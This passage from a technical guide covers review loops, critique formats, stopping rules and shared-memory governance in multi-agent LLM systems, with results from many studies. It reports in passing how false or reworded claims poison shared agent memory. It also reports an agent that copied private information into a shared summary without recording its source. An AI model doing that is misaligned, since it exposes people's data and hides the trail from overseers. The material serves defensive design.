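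### Four ways to solve an olympiad problem

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, measured each event separately on 4,181 olympiad mathematics problems. Every agent ran on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The researchers compared four protocols:

- One attempt: the model answers once.
- One agent with retries: the same model may submit up to three answers.
- Reviewed pipeline: a planner outlines a solution, an executor writes the candidate, and a reviewer approves it or sends it back. The pipeline has two such rounds before each of up to three submissions.
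- Group discussion: three agents discuss one shared candidate, and all three must approve it before each of up to three submissions.

After a failed submission, an evaluator with access to the reference answer reported the failure and could add a hint that didn't reveal the answer. The one-attempt system could not resubmit.

| | One attempt | One agent with retries | Reviewed pipeline | Group discussion |
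|---|---|---|---|---|
| First submission right | 56.8% | 57.4% | 72.8% | 78.6% |
| Final accuracy | 56.8% | 78.8% | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| Tokens per problem | 18,385 | 48,123 | 400,351 | 616,499 |

Retries alone added 22 points, which is 77% of the pipeline's gain over one attempt and 68% of the group's. A builder whose system can test its answers reliably, for instance by running code, should therefore try plain retries before adding a reviewer.

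The first row is the better guide for most systems, because they have no evaluator that knows the answer. In that row, the pipeline gained 15.4 points over the single agent and the group gained 21.2. Nearly all of the benefit came on harder problems. On the two easiest of the benchmark's ten difficulty levels, working together added at most about 2 points.

The pipeline used 8 times as many tokens as one agent with retries, and the group used 13 times as many. Each team used about 5.5 million extra tokens for every additional problem it solved compared with retries. With the pipeline's token budget, the model could have attempted each problem about 21 times and submitted its most common answer, but Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

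### Where the critiques were lost

The pipeline's dedicated reviewer was right more often when it objected, but its objections had much less effect.

| | Reviewed pipeline | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections that were justified (precision) | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Wrong candidates rejected (recall) | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| Justified rejections that changed the next candidate (uptake) | 33.6% | 93.5% |
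| Changed candidates that were then right (success) | 15.1% | 30.6% |
| Justified rejections that led to a repair | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Right candidates that stayed right after a false rejection | 92.1% | 70.8% |

Success matters a great deal too, although Yang and colleagues put most weight on uptake. If the pipeline had matched the group's 93.5% uptake but kept its own 15.1% success rate, 14.1% of justified rejections would have led to a repair, half the group's rate. Forcing the executor to change its answer would therefore have closed less than half of the gap in repair rates.

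In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the largest starting value that keeps a certain sequence bounded. The correct answer is 1 + 1/2²⁰²⁰, and the executor gave 1. The reviewer objected and proposed √(1 + 1/2²⁰¹⁹), but the pipeline still submitted 1. The paper presents this as a correct critique that the pipeline failed to use. The reviewer was right to reject 1, but its own answer was also wrong by a tiny amount, so adopting it would have raised uptake without solving the problem.

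Low uptake also protects correct answers from bad objections, as in Tanveer's experiment, where the specialist ignored most of the false rejections. The group's agents gave way more readily to both good and bad objections. Over a whole review loop, the pipeline repaired 11.0% of wrong candidates and damaged 3.5% of right ones, while the group repaired 25.7% and damaged 6.5%. By the break-even formula R / (R + D), review would stop helping the pipeline at 76% accuracy and the group at 80%. These limits are close, although the group repaired more than twice the share of wrong candidates.

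The net gain from review was also similar, at 5.8 points for the pipeline and 6.7 for the group. These figures imply that about 36% of the pipeline's candidates were right before review, compared with about 59% of the group's. Part of that difference arises because the counts include retries, and the pipeline failed more often, so it retried more hard problems. But the group probably also had better candidates to begin with, since three agents could each propose an answer before the harness chose one to review. Some of the group's lead therefore does not come from how agents respond to critiques.

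### Changing how the critique arrives

Yang and colleagues tested the link between reviewer and executor more directly by running two variants of the pipeline on all 4,181 problems. The original pipeline passed the critique to the executor in a separate advice field. One variant kept that field but required the executor to begin by acknowledging the reviewer's points. The other put the critique in the executor's working context, next to the candidate it was revising.

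| Pipeline | First submission right | Final accuracy | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.8% | 85.2% | 34% |
| Forced acknowledgment | 71.0% | 82.5% | 18–20% |
| Critique in working context | 74.5% | 86.3% | 23–25% |
| Group discussion, for comparison | 78.6% | 89.2% | 94% |

The paper gives two slightly different uptake figures for each variant. Forced acknowledgment lowered both accuracy and uptake, perhaps because the executor could meet the new requirement by writing a sentence without changing its answer. A harness should check whether the disputed part of the candidate answer has changed, since an agent's statement that it considered a point is poor evidence that it acted on it.

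Putting the critique in the working context raised final accuracy by 1.1 points over the original pipeline, but uptake fell. This variant improved follow-through only in comparison with forced acknowledgment. Yang and colleagues suggest that it may have helped the executor solve some problems before the reviewer had anything to object to. The placement is easy to try, but this experiment doesn't show that it makes specialists use critiques more.

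Comparing the pipeline with the group can't isolate the effect of uptake either, because the two differ in their instructions, the number of agents proposing answers, what each agent can see, who must approve a submission and how many tokens they use. Their rules also affect how much uptake is measured. When a group member proposes a correction, the harness can replace the shared candidate with it, and the change counts as uptake even if the agent that wrote the original was never persuaded.

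A smaller test with Google's Gemma 3 27B, on 835 of the problems, shows why uptake alone is a poor target. The group again had much higher uptake than the pipeline (74.2% against 9.2%) but lower final accuracy (58.7% against 65.6%). It was also less accurate than a single agent with retries, which reached 60.5%.

### When the changed answer is wrong too

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) reports that 53% to 94% of changed answers were wrong, depending on the model and test. The study used three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 nano and gpt-oss-120b), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 1B. The models either debated in groups of three for five rounds or reviewed their own answers once, with no separate reviewer in either setup.

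The paper counts every changed answer as a "detected" error, but an agent might also change its answer because it copied another agent or made a slip while recalculating. The range therefore describes changed answers in general, not the failure rate of revisions made after a reviewer has flagged an error.

Revision can raise accuracy even when most changed answers are wrong, because replacing one wrong answer with another uses tokens but doesn't lower accuracy. When GPT-4.1 debated hard competition problems (AIME), 84% of its changed answers were wrong, yet accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. Nilayam and colleagues were therefore wrong to predict that extra rounds can't help while most changes are wrong.

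The paper also states that fewer than 2% of changes started from a right answer, which doesn't fit its accuracy figures. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its answers to GPQA Diamond, it changed 126 of them, and 43 of the new answers were right. Accuracy still fell from 66.5% to 64.5%, or by about 12 answers, so the model must have lost about 55 right answers, although a few of these may have become unreadable instead of changing. Changes from right to wrong seem to have been much more common than the paper states.

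Some mistakes are far easier to fix than others. *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied customer service agents that look up records and change orders through tools. A critic checks each action before it runs and, if it rejects one, sends it back with reasons. When trained critics found a faulty action by Qwen3-32B, their feedback led to a successful correction in 82–88% of cases. An agent that has chosen the wrong tool or broken a stated rule can often correct the mistake after a one-sentence explanation, while an agent with a wrong proof may need a new idea.

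### When the critic blocks too much

Stopping an action before it runs is valuable when nobody can undo it, as with a refund for the wrong purchase. But a critic that blocks actions can make the agent worse if it raises many false alarms. Saeidi and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B different critics and measured its average success across four kinds of customer service. The last column measures reliability as the share of tasks the agent would complete in all four runs.

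| Critic | Success in one run | Success in all four runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.1% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17.9% | 6.3% |
| Trained 4B critic | 31.8% | 15.9% |
| Trained 8B critic | 30.4% | 19.5% |

All three untrained critics did harm, although each was much larger than the trained ones. GPT-4.1 flagged about two thirds of correct actions. The trained critics flagged only 15–18% of correct actions and detected faulty ones about as well as GPT-4.1 did. The trained critics made the agent more consistent but didn't raise its success in a single run.

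The result also depends on the agent that receives the critique. The researchers trained another set of agents on successful runs that included critiques, and these resisted feedback about half as often as untrained ones. On retail, though, the 4B version completed 16.5% of tasks in all four runs when it worked alone and 9.6% with its critic. On airline and telecom tasks, which neither model had trained on, the 8B agent did better with its critic. The telecom set has only 18 tasks, so its results are especially uncertain.

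Depending on the setting, the agent could revise a rejected action for up to two, three, four or five rounds. Raising the limit increased token use but didn't steadily improve reliability. Qwen3-32B was most reliable with a limit of three rounds and the trained 4B agent with four, so a limit tuned for one agent may not suit another.

### Choosing a format for the critique

A harness can return a critique in at least four ways, and it can combine them.

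| Format | What the specialist receives | Suitable for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A description of possible problems | Style, judgment and open questions | The specialist ignores it, or changes something that was fine |
| Required fix | The error and the exact change to make | Local errors with a known correction | The specialist copies the reviewer's mistake |
| Failing test | An input, the expected result and the actual result | Code, calculations and fixed rules | The specialist fixes that case and misses others |
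| Blocked acceptance | A refusal to continue until a condition is met | Actions that nobody can undo, and firm requirements | False rejections force bad changes or endless rounds |

A reviewer that only gives advice suits work where someone else should make the decision. In *CoWriter* (2026), a writing assistant, the reviewer reads only the current document and the writing goal, then lists strengths, issues and suggested fixes. The lead agent shows this list to the human author, who can ignore a bad suggestion.

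*Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) offers a compact form for a required fix, with one sentence saying what was wrong, followed by "Instead:" and the concrete correct action. The paper uses these critiques to train agents, but a reviewer in a live system could write them the same way. The reviewer would also need to cite its evidence so that the specialist can check the proposed fix before adopting it.

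Telling a model only that a step looks wrong helps much less. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a detector flagged suspicious steps and the harness prompted the model to recompute them. This corrected at most 11.8% of the errors, but the model kept every correct step that the detector had flagged by mistake.

*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) checks a model's reasoning while the model is still writing. When the checker finds an error, the harness inserts a correction at that point, before later steps can build on the mistake. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points with 6–7% more tokens and no extra model calls. The method can't correct errors in prose or in other steps that a program can't check.

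In the earlier COBOL example, the failing test showed the specialist exactly what was wrong and let it confirm the repair by running the same transaction again. For a report, the reviewer can point to a cited page and the figure that should match it. The reviewer should also state the rule behind the test, because a specialist that sees only one failing case may write an exception for that case.

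Blocking acceptance until a condition is met works best when the condition is objective. *WinSyn* (2026) describes a system that builds test questions about company data. A language model critiques each item, but a fixed program decides whether it passes, so a mistaken critique can't block an item that satisfies the program. If the item fails, a model revises it using the critique. The harness saves every version and stops revision when the item passes or reaches the round limit.

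More detailed feedback isn't necessarily better for open-ended writing. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) compared revisions based on experts' written critiques with revisions based only on their votes. Among the responses experts picked as best, 52% of the critique-based ones needed no further improvement, compared with 41% of the vote-based ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.55).

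### Calculating whether another revision is worthwhile

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, treat stopping as a decision about one candidate. Let p be the chance that it is right, given the verdicts so far. Let r be the chance that a revision repairs it if it is wrong, and d the chance that a revision damages it if it is right. One more revision changes the expected accuracy by

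(1 − p)r − p·d

The harness should send the candidate back only when this is positive, which happens when p is below r / (r + d). The earlier break-even rule is similar, but its R and D include the reviewer's chance of rejecting the candidate, while r and d apply after the harness has decided to revise.

The invented system from earlier has 80% uptake, so r is 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 and d is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. With these values, a revision is worthwhile only if the candidate has less than a 40% chance of being right.

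The reviewer in that system rejects 62.5% of wrong candidates and 5% of right ones. If 90% of candidates are right before review, the chance that a rejected one is right is

(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.625) = 0.045 / 0.1075 ≈ 42%

This is just above the limit, so revising after a single rejection would lower accuracy slightly. If a second, independent reviewer with the same error rates also rejects the candidate, the chance that it is right falls to about 5%, and a revision is clearly worthwhile. A second verdict from the same model would add less information. If only half of the candidates were right to begin with, one rejection would be enough to justify a revision.

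A reviewer's acceptance of a revised answer is also weaker evidence that the answer is right than it may seem. In the same invented system, a revised answer has a 40% chance of being right, whether or not the earlier version was. If the reviewer then accepts it, the chance rises to only 63%. The harness can record how many times an answer has been revised, so that the supervisor can request a stronger check for one that passed only on the third try.

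Wu and colleagues estimate r and d from up to 300 labelled pairs of candidates before and after revision. In a stress test on GSM8K, their rule used 0.72 rounds of repair on average, and its final accuracy was 60.6 points higher than with a fixed five rounds. The comparison favours the rule, because a reviser that tends to damage correct answers has many chances to do so over five rounds. The estimates become unreliable when the reviewer can barely distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so Wu and colleagues propose keeping the existing candidate in those cases unless a new one does better by a clear margin.

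### Stopping rules

Few builders will calculate p for every candidate, and simpler rules can prevent most of the waste. The harness can check them in this order after each review:

| Reason to stop | When it applies | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The candidate passes every required check | Returns that candidate |
| Sent to a person | Evidence is missing, the assignment is in dispute, or the next action can't be undone | Sends the candidate, the objection and the evidence |
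| Repeated objection | The reviewer repeats an objection after a revision, or reverses an earlier one | Asks a different reviewer or a person |
| No change | Two revisions in a row leave the substance the same | Keeps the best-checked version and lists any open objections |
| Budget spent | The job reaches its limit on rounds, tokens or time | Returns the best-checked version, marked as unfinished |

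The loop always needs a limit on rounds, because the other stopping conditions may never be met. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) tested a writer and a critic, both running Llama 3.1 8B, with a limit of six rounds. On 60 questions that required combining facts from several passages, the rule that waited for the critic's approval never ended the loop early, so every question took all six rounds.

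A rule that stopped once two revisions in a row had barely changed the draft's meaning did better. It saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality (p = 0.81). Stopping after three rounds saved 53%, also without a detectable loss. In this system, returning the first draft without any revision saved the most, 86%, and scored slightly higher than six rounds, though the difference could be chance.

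Checking quality after every round can use more tokens than it saves. When Shrivastava added a model that scored each draft, the loop stopped earlier but used 129% more tokens than six full rounds. Choosing the highest-scoring draft of each set raised the average score by 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Shrivastava used the same noisy scores to choose the drafts and to measure the gain, which exaggerates it. The scorer also had the reference answer, which a working system wouldn't have.

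Similarity between drafts can also mislead, because changing one digit can correct a figure while leaving the text almost identical. For factual work, the harness should compare the figures, dates and other required fields directly. *AstroReview* (2025), which reviews and improves telescope proposals, stops early only when the drafts are nearly identical and the score has risen by less than one point. It runs at most three rounds. It also reports writers that made only superficial edits and reviewers that repeated the same comments, which are good reasons to track individual objections.

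Early revisions often bring most of the improvement. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found that edits shrank quickly when a model kept refining its own text. In *SEPAL* (2026), where critics guide a team's revisions, the first exchange raised accuracy from 72.6% to 75.9%. Three more exchanges added only 0.4 points, because the share of answers repaired grew by 1.3 points while the share damaged grew by 0.9. The best limit on exchanges also varied by task, since the later ones helped on one test and hurt on another.

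More review within each attempt had mixed effects on the olympiad problems too. When Yang and colleagues raised the pipeline's average number of rounds from 1.17 to 2.06, final accuracy rose from 85.2% to 86.3%, but token use rose by 39%. Of the right answers it falsely rejected, the pipeline turned 18.3% into wrong ones, up from 8.3%.

*More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) concludes that one round of review is best, because a second always did worse in its tests. That is too strong as a general rule, since a second round helped on average in the Terminal-Bench experiment. But the paper identifies a fault that any system could have. The reviewer shifted its attention from the work to the earlier conversation about it. The paper recommends showing a later reviewer the work and a structured summary of past findings, but not the raw conversation.

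A reviewer told to find errors may also invent them once the real ones are gone. *CLFEC* (2026), a study of corrections to Chinese professional writing, found the most false corrections per text in passages that had no errors. Models changed style and wording even when told not to, and a second pass made this worse. The instructions for each round should therefore allow the reviewer to report that no faults remain.

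### Three rounds on one figure

In an invented run of the debt job, Northfield's correct figure under the assignment's definition is $960 million ($840 million long-term plus $120 million short-term), which excludes its $150 million of leases. The harness always runs three rounds and prompts the reviewer to look for remaining faults.

| Round | Figure reviewed | Reviewer's objection | Revised figure | Result |
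|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $840 million | Some of the debt seems to be missing. | $990 million | Changed, but still wrong |
| 2 | $990 million | Remove the $150 million of leases and add the $120 million of short-term borrowings on the balance sheet. | $960 million | Repaired |
| 3 | $960 million | The total leaves out lease liabilities. | $1,110 million | Damaged |

In the first round, the reviewer finds a real error, but its advice is so vague that the specialist adds the wrong item. In the second, the reviewer names the items and the source, and the specialist fixes the figure. In the third, the reviewer uses a common definition of debt that conflicts with the assignment.

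A rule that stops the loop when the figure stops changing wouldn't help here, because the figure changes every time. If the harness had checked the components against the balance sheet and the assignment's definition, it would have accepted the second revision and ended the loop. It could also have detected that the third objection reversed part of the second, and sent the dispute to a person instead of the specialist.

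## Deciding what may be written to shared memory

When a review loop ends, the harness may write the result to shared memory, where other agents can build on it. The system therefore needs rules for what agents may write, what each entry must record and how to withdraw an entry that turns out to be wrong.

### How one false entry reaches many agents

Take an invented memory in which 5% of entries are false. If an agent reads ten entries, the chance that it meets at least one false one is

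1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Now add a check that removes 80% of false entries and 5% of true ones before they enter the memory. Of every 100 proposed entries, 1 false one and about 90 true ones remain, so about 1.1% of the memory is false. The chance falls to

1 − 0.989¹⁰ ≈ 10%

The check removes 4 false entries and 4.75 true ones per 100. This is a reasonable tradeoff if the agents can easily redo the lost work.

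Both figures assume that each entry is false independently of the others, but real errors cluster. A specialist that misreads a definition may write five wrong entries in a row. Agents working on the same subject also read overlapping sets of entries, because they search for the same things. If five agents each read a different random ten entries from the unchecked memory, the chance that all five read at least one false entry is only 1%, compared with 40% if they all read the same ten.

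An agent that reads a false entry often repeats it. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had teams of six agents share a memory of invented facts. A separate model then answered a question using only that memory. The study used Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. When the memory held one false entry on the subject and no true one, the answer repeated the false claim in 97–99% of tests, which is expected because the model had no other source.

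When memory held a true entry alongside the false one, the model gave only the false value in 15% of 160 tests and gave both values in another 29%. With three or more false entries against one true one, the share of answers that gave only the false value rose to 42%. These results come from a single type of scenario, but they suggest that unresolved disagreements should stay visible in shared memory.

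Errors can also build up over time. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested single agents that used their own past work as examples. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o mini. All versions started with the same small set of examples, and the table shows their success rates under different rules for adding more.

| What the agent added | Health records | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
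|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All its work | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that the answer key confirmed | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything gave worse results than adding nothing on all three tasks. Storing only what a model approved helped a great deal on the health records task, but on the driving task the agent would have done better with just its original examples.

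### A proof search that stored its own refutations

*VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system whose reviewers and shared memory both depended entirely on language models. The system searched for a proof about error-correcting codes for two parties who exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them. The problem is to find the largest share of erasures that a code can survive, called α*, which mathematicians know lies between 3/5 and 2/3. The system wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, so no proof assistant could check them.

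A prover agent writes an attempt, and a coordinator decides whether it is presented as complete. If so, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro review it, and all three must approve. Another agent then extracts lemmas, or intermediate results, from the attempts and reviews, and the system stores them in a library that later provers can search. The researchers ran the system three times with different provers.

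| Prover | Hours | Cost | Attempts | Attempts reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3 | $3,517 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.4 | $1,947 | 12 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.9 | $229 | 15 | 2 |
| Total | 186.6 | $5,694 | 37 | 12 |

Ten of the 36 verdicts expected from the 12 reviewed attempts were missing, all of them Claude's. Eight times the harness found no readable verdict in the reply, and twice the call to the model failed. The harness recorded each missing verdict as a rejection. Because approval had to be unanimous, 10 of the 12 attempts could not have passed even with a perfect proof. The stored result looked the same as three genuine rejections, so the operators had no warning.

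These failures didn't change any outcome, because GPT-5.4 rejected all 12 attempts, but they would have blocked a correct proof. Even occasional failures matter under a unanimity rule. If three reviewers each failed to reply 5% of the time, 14% of candidates couldn't pass. One retry would lower this to less than 1% if the failures were independent. A retry might not have helped here, since Xu and colleagues suspect a recurring problem in how the harness read Claude's replies.

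A harness should therefore record "no verdict" separately from "reject". It can hold the candidate while it retries the reviewer, then tries a substitute, and finally alerts a person. It also shouldn't treat an error as an approval, since that would let unchecked work into shared memory.

Second, Gemini approved three attempts that GPT-5.4 rejected. Each was a claimed solution with the answer 2/3. With Gemini as the only reviewer, the system would have announced a solution three times. Claude gave a real verdict on only two attempts, so for at least one of the three, GPT-5.4 must have been the only model to object.

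This only weakly supports the earlier advice to use reviewers from different model families. No expert judged the three proofs, and Xu and colleagues didn't test whether a second review by Gemini would have caught the same faults.

Of the 93 lemmas added to the library during the runs, 24 (26%) came from reviews, all of attempts that the panel had rejected. One of these lemmas was "Balancing p with 1/2 − p/8 gives p = 4/9, not 5/8." The reviewer was correcting a calculation in a failed proof. Without that context, a later prover could mistake 4/9 for an established fact about the problem. Other lemmas were true but useless, such as that any p between 3/5 and 4/5 exceeds 3/5.

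The extraction rule allowed only statements that the source both stated and proved. It worked fairly well on bad proofs. When provers were told to invent an argument, the extractor took 0.25 lemmas per attempt, compared with 3.82 from genuine attempts. But a critique often assumes a claim to show that it leads to a contradiction, and the extractor could copy the conclusion without the assumption behind it.

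Later provers saw these lemmas. Of 1,469 answers from the library, 174 (11.8%) cited at least one lemma from a critique, and 21 of the 24 lemmas appeared in some answer. Of those 174 answers, 168 went to the run with GPT-5.4 as prover. None of that run's own attempts reached the reviewers, so the lemmas it received must have come from the other runs through the shared library.

The study measured exposure, not harm. It doesn't show how many of the 24 lemmas were wrong, whether provers relied on them or whether the proofs would have been better without them. The other 69 lemmas had not passed review either, because they came from attempts that the panel had rejected or never seen. None of the runs made progress on the problem. To measure harm, the researchers would have to repeat the search without the critique lemmas.

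### What a check can recognise

A filter that judges entries by relevance, novelty and recency can miss false ones. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) gives the example of an entry that lists Alice's graduation year as 2015 when the source has 2012. The wrong year is as relevant, new and recent as the right one, so detecting the error requires comparing the entry with its source.

Even that catches only misreadings, so an accurate copy of a false source will pass. Li and colleagues tested several rules for admitting claims to memory in scenarios with false sources. The table shows four of these rules in teams running on Claude Opus 5.

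| Rule for admitting a claim | False claims admitted | True claims admitted |
|---|---|---|
| At least one source supports it and none contradicts it | 67.2% | 52.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 judges that it should enter | 47.3% | 43.5% |
| Two sources support it, counting near-identical texts once | 25.0% | 10.8% |
| A current, authoritative source supports it and none contradicts it | 12.0% | 34.8% |

Only the last rule admitted a larger share of true claims than of false ones. The model's judgment blocked about half of the true claims and about half of the false ones, so it separated them no better than chance. The differences are rough because unrestricted teams on Claude produced only about 56 false claims.

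The authority rule also depends on accurate labels. When the researchers labelled a reworded copy of a false claim as an official register document, the final answer repeated the claim in an average of 70% of tests across the four models.

A different weakness of counting sources is that an agent can read a claim in memory, reword it, and seem to provide a second source. The rule that required two sources blocked exact copies but admitted most reworded ones. A similar rule, given perfect information about which sources had copied from each other, stopped both exact and reworded copies but still admitted 95% of false claims that had independent support. Some false entries will get through any check of this kind, so the memory also needs a way to withdraw them.

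Agents that read shared memory can partly protect themselves if they know where each claim came from. Anthropic gave an agent reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied, and didn't warn it that any might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so the agent could notice when one source kept contradicting the others. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. If entries in shared memory don't name their source, an agent can't learn which source to distrust.

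### Four ways a shared memory fails

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) treats shared memory as a database problem. It lists four failures, proposes a remedy for each and tests the remedies in MemClaw, a commercial memory service.

| Failure | Remedy | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage: an agent reads an entry it has no right to see | Check the reader's permissions at every retrieval | Failed at first; after a fix, 0 of 36 forbidden requests by entry number succeeded |
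| Stale entries: agents go on using an old value after an update | Make updates visible quickly and mark old values as outdated | All 8 new facts appeared in the first search after writing |
| Lasting contradictions: conflicting entries both stay active | Link the newer entry to the one it replaces | Worked in all 90 cases where both entries got in |
| Lost provenance: nobody can trace an entry to its origin | Store the writer and the entries it drew on | All 50 four-step chains led back to the right writers |

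The leak occurred when the service fetched an entry by its number. The service had the requesting agent's identity but checked only that the agent belonged to the right customer. The company fixed this a day after the main tests. Searches also returned another group's entries in 72 of 164 attempts, although a separate search test found no leaks in 80 attempts. A builder should test every route to an entry, since a rule that works on one route may be missing from another.

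The contradiction result is less reassuring than it looks because MemClaw checks for contradictions only after rejecting any entry that closely resembles an existing one. If memory already holds "Northfield's total borrowings are $960 million", the filter may discard the same sentence with $1,110 million as a duplicate. The filter rejected 206 of 400 writes, though some were exact repeats that the test program had produced by mistake. MemClaw detected a contradiction in only 98 of 200 cases. A harness can avoid the problem by comparing the values in two similar entries before rejecting either.

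Margalit and colleagues evaluated their own product and didn't compare it with any other system. They published their logs and reported the faults prominently. But the tests checked only whether the memory stored and returned entries properly, so they don't show that agents using it gave more correct answers.

### A record for every entry

A useful entry needs more than its text. Seven fields cover most of the problems described so far.

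| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Claim | One statement, including any condition it depends on |
| Source | The document, tool result or agent output behind it, and any earlier entries it uses |
| Status | Proposed, accepted, rejected, due for rechecking, replaced or withdrawn, and any limit on its use |
| Reviewer | Who or what checked it, and what the check covered |
| Evidence | The page, test or calculation that supports it |
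| Date | When the agent wrote it, and the period it describes |
| Replaces | The earlier entry or claim that it corrects |

The lemma from the proof search shows the difference. The library stored only this text:

> Balancing p with 1/2 − p/8 gives p = 4/9, not 5/8.

In the new format it could look like this. The attempt number, step, check and date are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Attempt 14 solves p = 1/2 − p/8 and gets 5/8. The correct solution is 4/9. |
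| Source | A review of attempt 14, which the panel rejected |
| Status | Accepted as an objection to attempt 14. Not a result about α*. |
| Reviewer | A script solved the equation. Nobody has checked whether the equation applies to the problem. |
| Evidence | Step 6 of attempt 14 and the script's output |
| Date | 12 September 2026 |
| Replaces | The value 5/8 in step 6 of attempt 14 |

A prover can now use the entry to avoid repeating a mistake without taking 4/9 for a known result. The harness can also keep the entry out of searches for proved lemmas. Xu and colleagues suggest a simpler alternative: take no lemmas from critiques. That loses any real mathematics in the critiques, but it is a sensible default if the harness can't label entries reliably.

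The status should describe the statement separately from the work done on it. In the Fermat project, the platform marked a statement as proved only after accepting a proof. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked that a statement was true as written before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false statements early.

Some evidence suggests that links to sources improve results. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, gave an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash a set of lessons from earlier tasks. In one version, each lesson linked to a summary and the full record of the run it came from. The agent had instructions to open these when a lesson lacked detail, conflicted with another or came from a failed run.

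The average score was 90.2 with the links and 87.0 with the lessons alone. On tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, its failure rate was 4.5% with the links and 6.5% with the lessons alone. But the linked version also did better in runs where the agent never opened a source, so reading the evidence doesn't explain the whole gain. The lessons were for a single agent, and shared working state may behave differently.

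### Withdrawing an entry

The source links also show what to reconsider when a source turns out to be wrong. A harness can follow these rules:

1. Mark the source as rejected, with the reason and the date.
2. Find every entry that used it, then every entry that used those, and mark them all for rechecking.
3. Leave the marked entries out of ordinary searches, but keep their text and history.
4. Restore an entry if it has enough support without the rejected source. Otherwise, withdraw it.
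5. Notify the agents that read a marked entry, and reopen any result or pending action that relied on it.

Suppose that in the debt example, Northfield's $960 million came from a draft annual report, and the final version gives $1,000 million. If the second company owes $980 million, correcting only Northfield's entry would leave a comparison in memory that wrongly shows the second company owing more.

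In *PACMI*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which recorded the reasons for each conclusion and revised it when a reason failed. Their system, PACMI, does this for agent memory. They tested it on 100 small cases, each with six old entries, one new fact and three questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the answers.

PACMI answered 99% of the questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. Most of the advantage came from a step that warned the answering model when a question relied on an outdated fact. Without the step that follows links to dependent entries, the system made 11 errors in 300 answers instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). The cases were so small that the model nearly always received the new fact anyway. The researchers also supplied the links between entries, which a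 working system would have to record for itself.

The same experiment gives a clearer reason to mark old entries instead of overwriting them. A version in which a model rewrote entries in place answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, because it had destroyed the old values. Repeated rewriting can also damage current knowledge. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that small errors accumulate with each rewrite. In one case, an agent got worse at the same problems its memory was built from.

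Shared memory can keep old entries, but once someone has settled a dispute, ordinary searches should return only the current one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered facts and told them that later facts replaced earlier ones. When the four included the current answer and three unrelated facts, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B answered all 74 questions correctly. Replacing one unrelated fact with the outdated answer lowered accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. The effect may have been larger because the outdated answers often matched real-world knowledge, while the new ones were invented.

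Systems differ in how they handle entries that depend on a rejected one. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that withdraws every conclusion drawn from a rejected entry and holds back summaries until an agent rebuilds them. It also tries to reverse actions based on the entry and logs those it can't reverse. Withdrawing everything at once is safer before a payment or another action that nobody can undo. For a research report, rechecking conclusions before withdrawing them avoids losing those that have other support.

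Of the nine designs tested, only MemTX caused no wrong refunds or similar harm with any of the five models, which ranged from Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.5. The researchers wrote the tests around the failures that their design addresses, so the other designs may have been at a disadvantage. All nine designs failed on one group of harder cases with every model. In these cases, an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. GPT-5.5 did this without recording the source, so the information could not be traced through the memory.

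Agents can't be relied on to declare their sources. In the admission experiments by Li and colleagues, agents running on Qwen never reported that a claim drew on shared memory. The harness can instead log every entry an agent reads before it writes a new one. This log will list too many possible sources, because an agent may read ten entries and use one. Withdrawing a source will therefore trigger rechecks of some sound entries, but it is much less likely to miss a conclusion that depends on that source.

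## Measuring whether memory and review raised correctness

A builder can find out whether a system's memory and reviewer raised accuracy only by running the same fixed set of tasks with and without each of them. No agent should be able to see or call the grader. Before the test, the builder should write down the smallest gain that would justify the extra cost.

### Six versions of the system

Every version starts each task from the same state, with the same models, tools and time limits.

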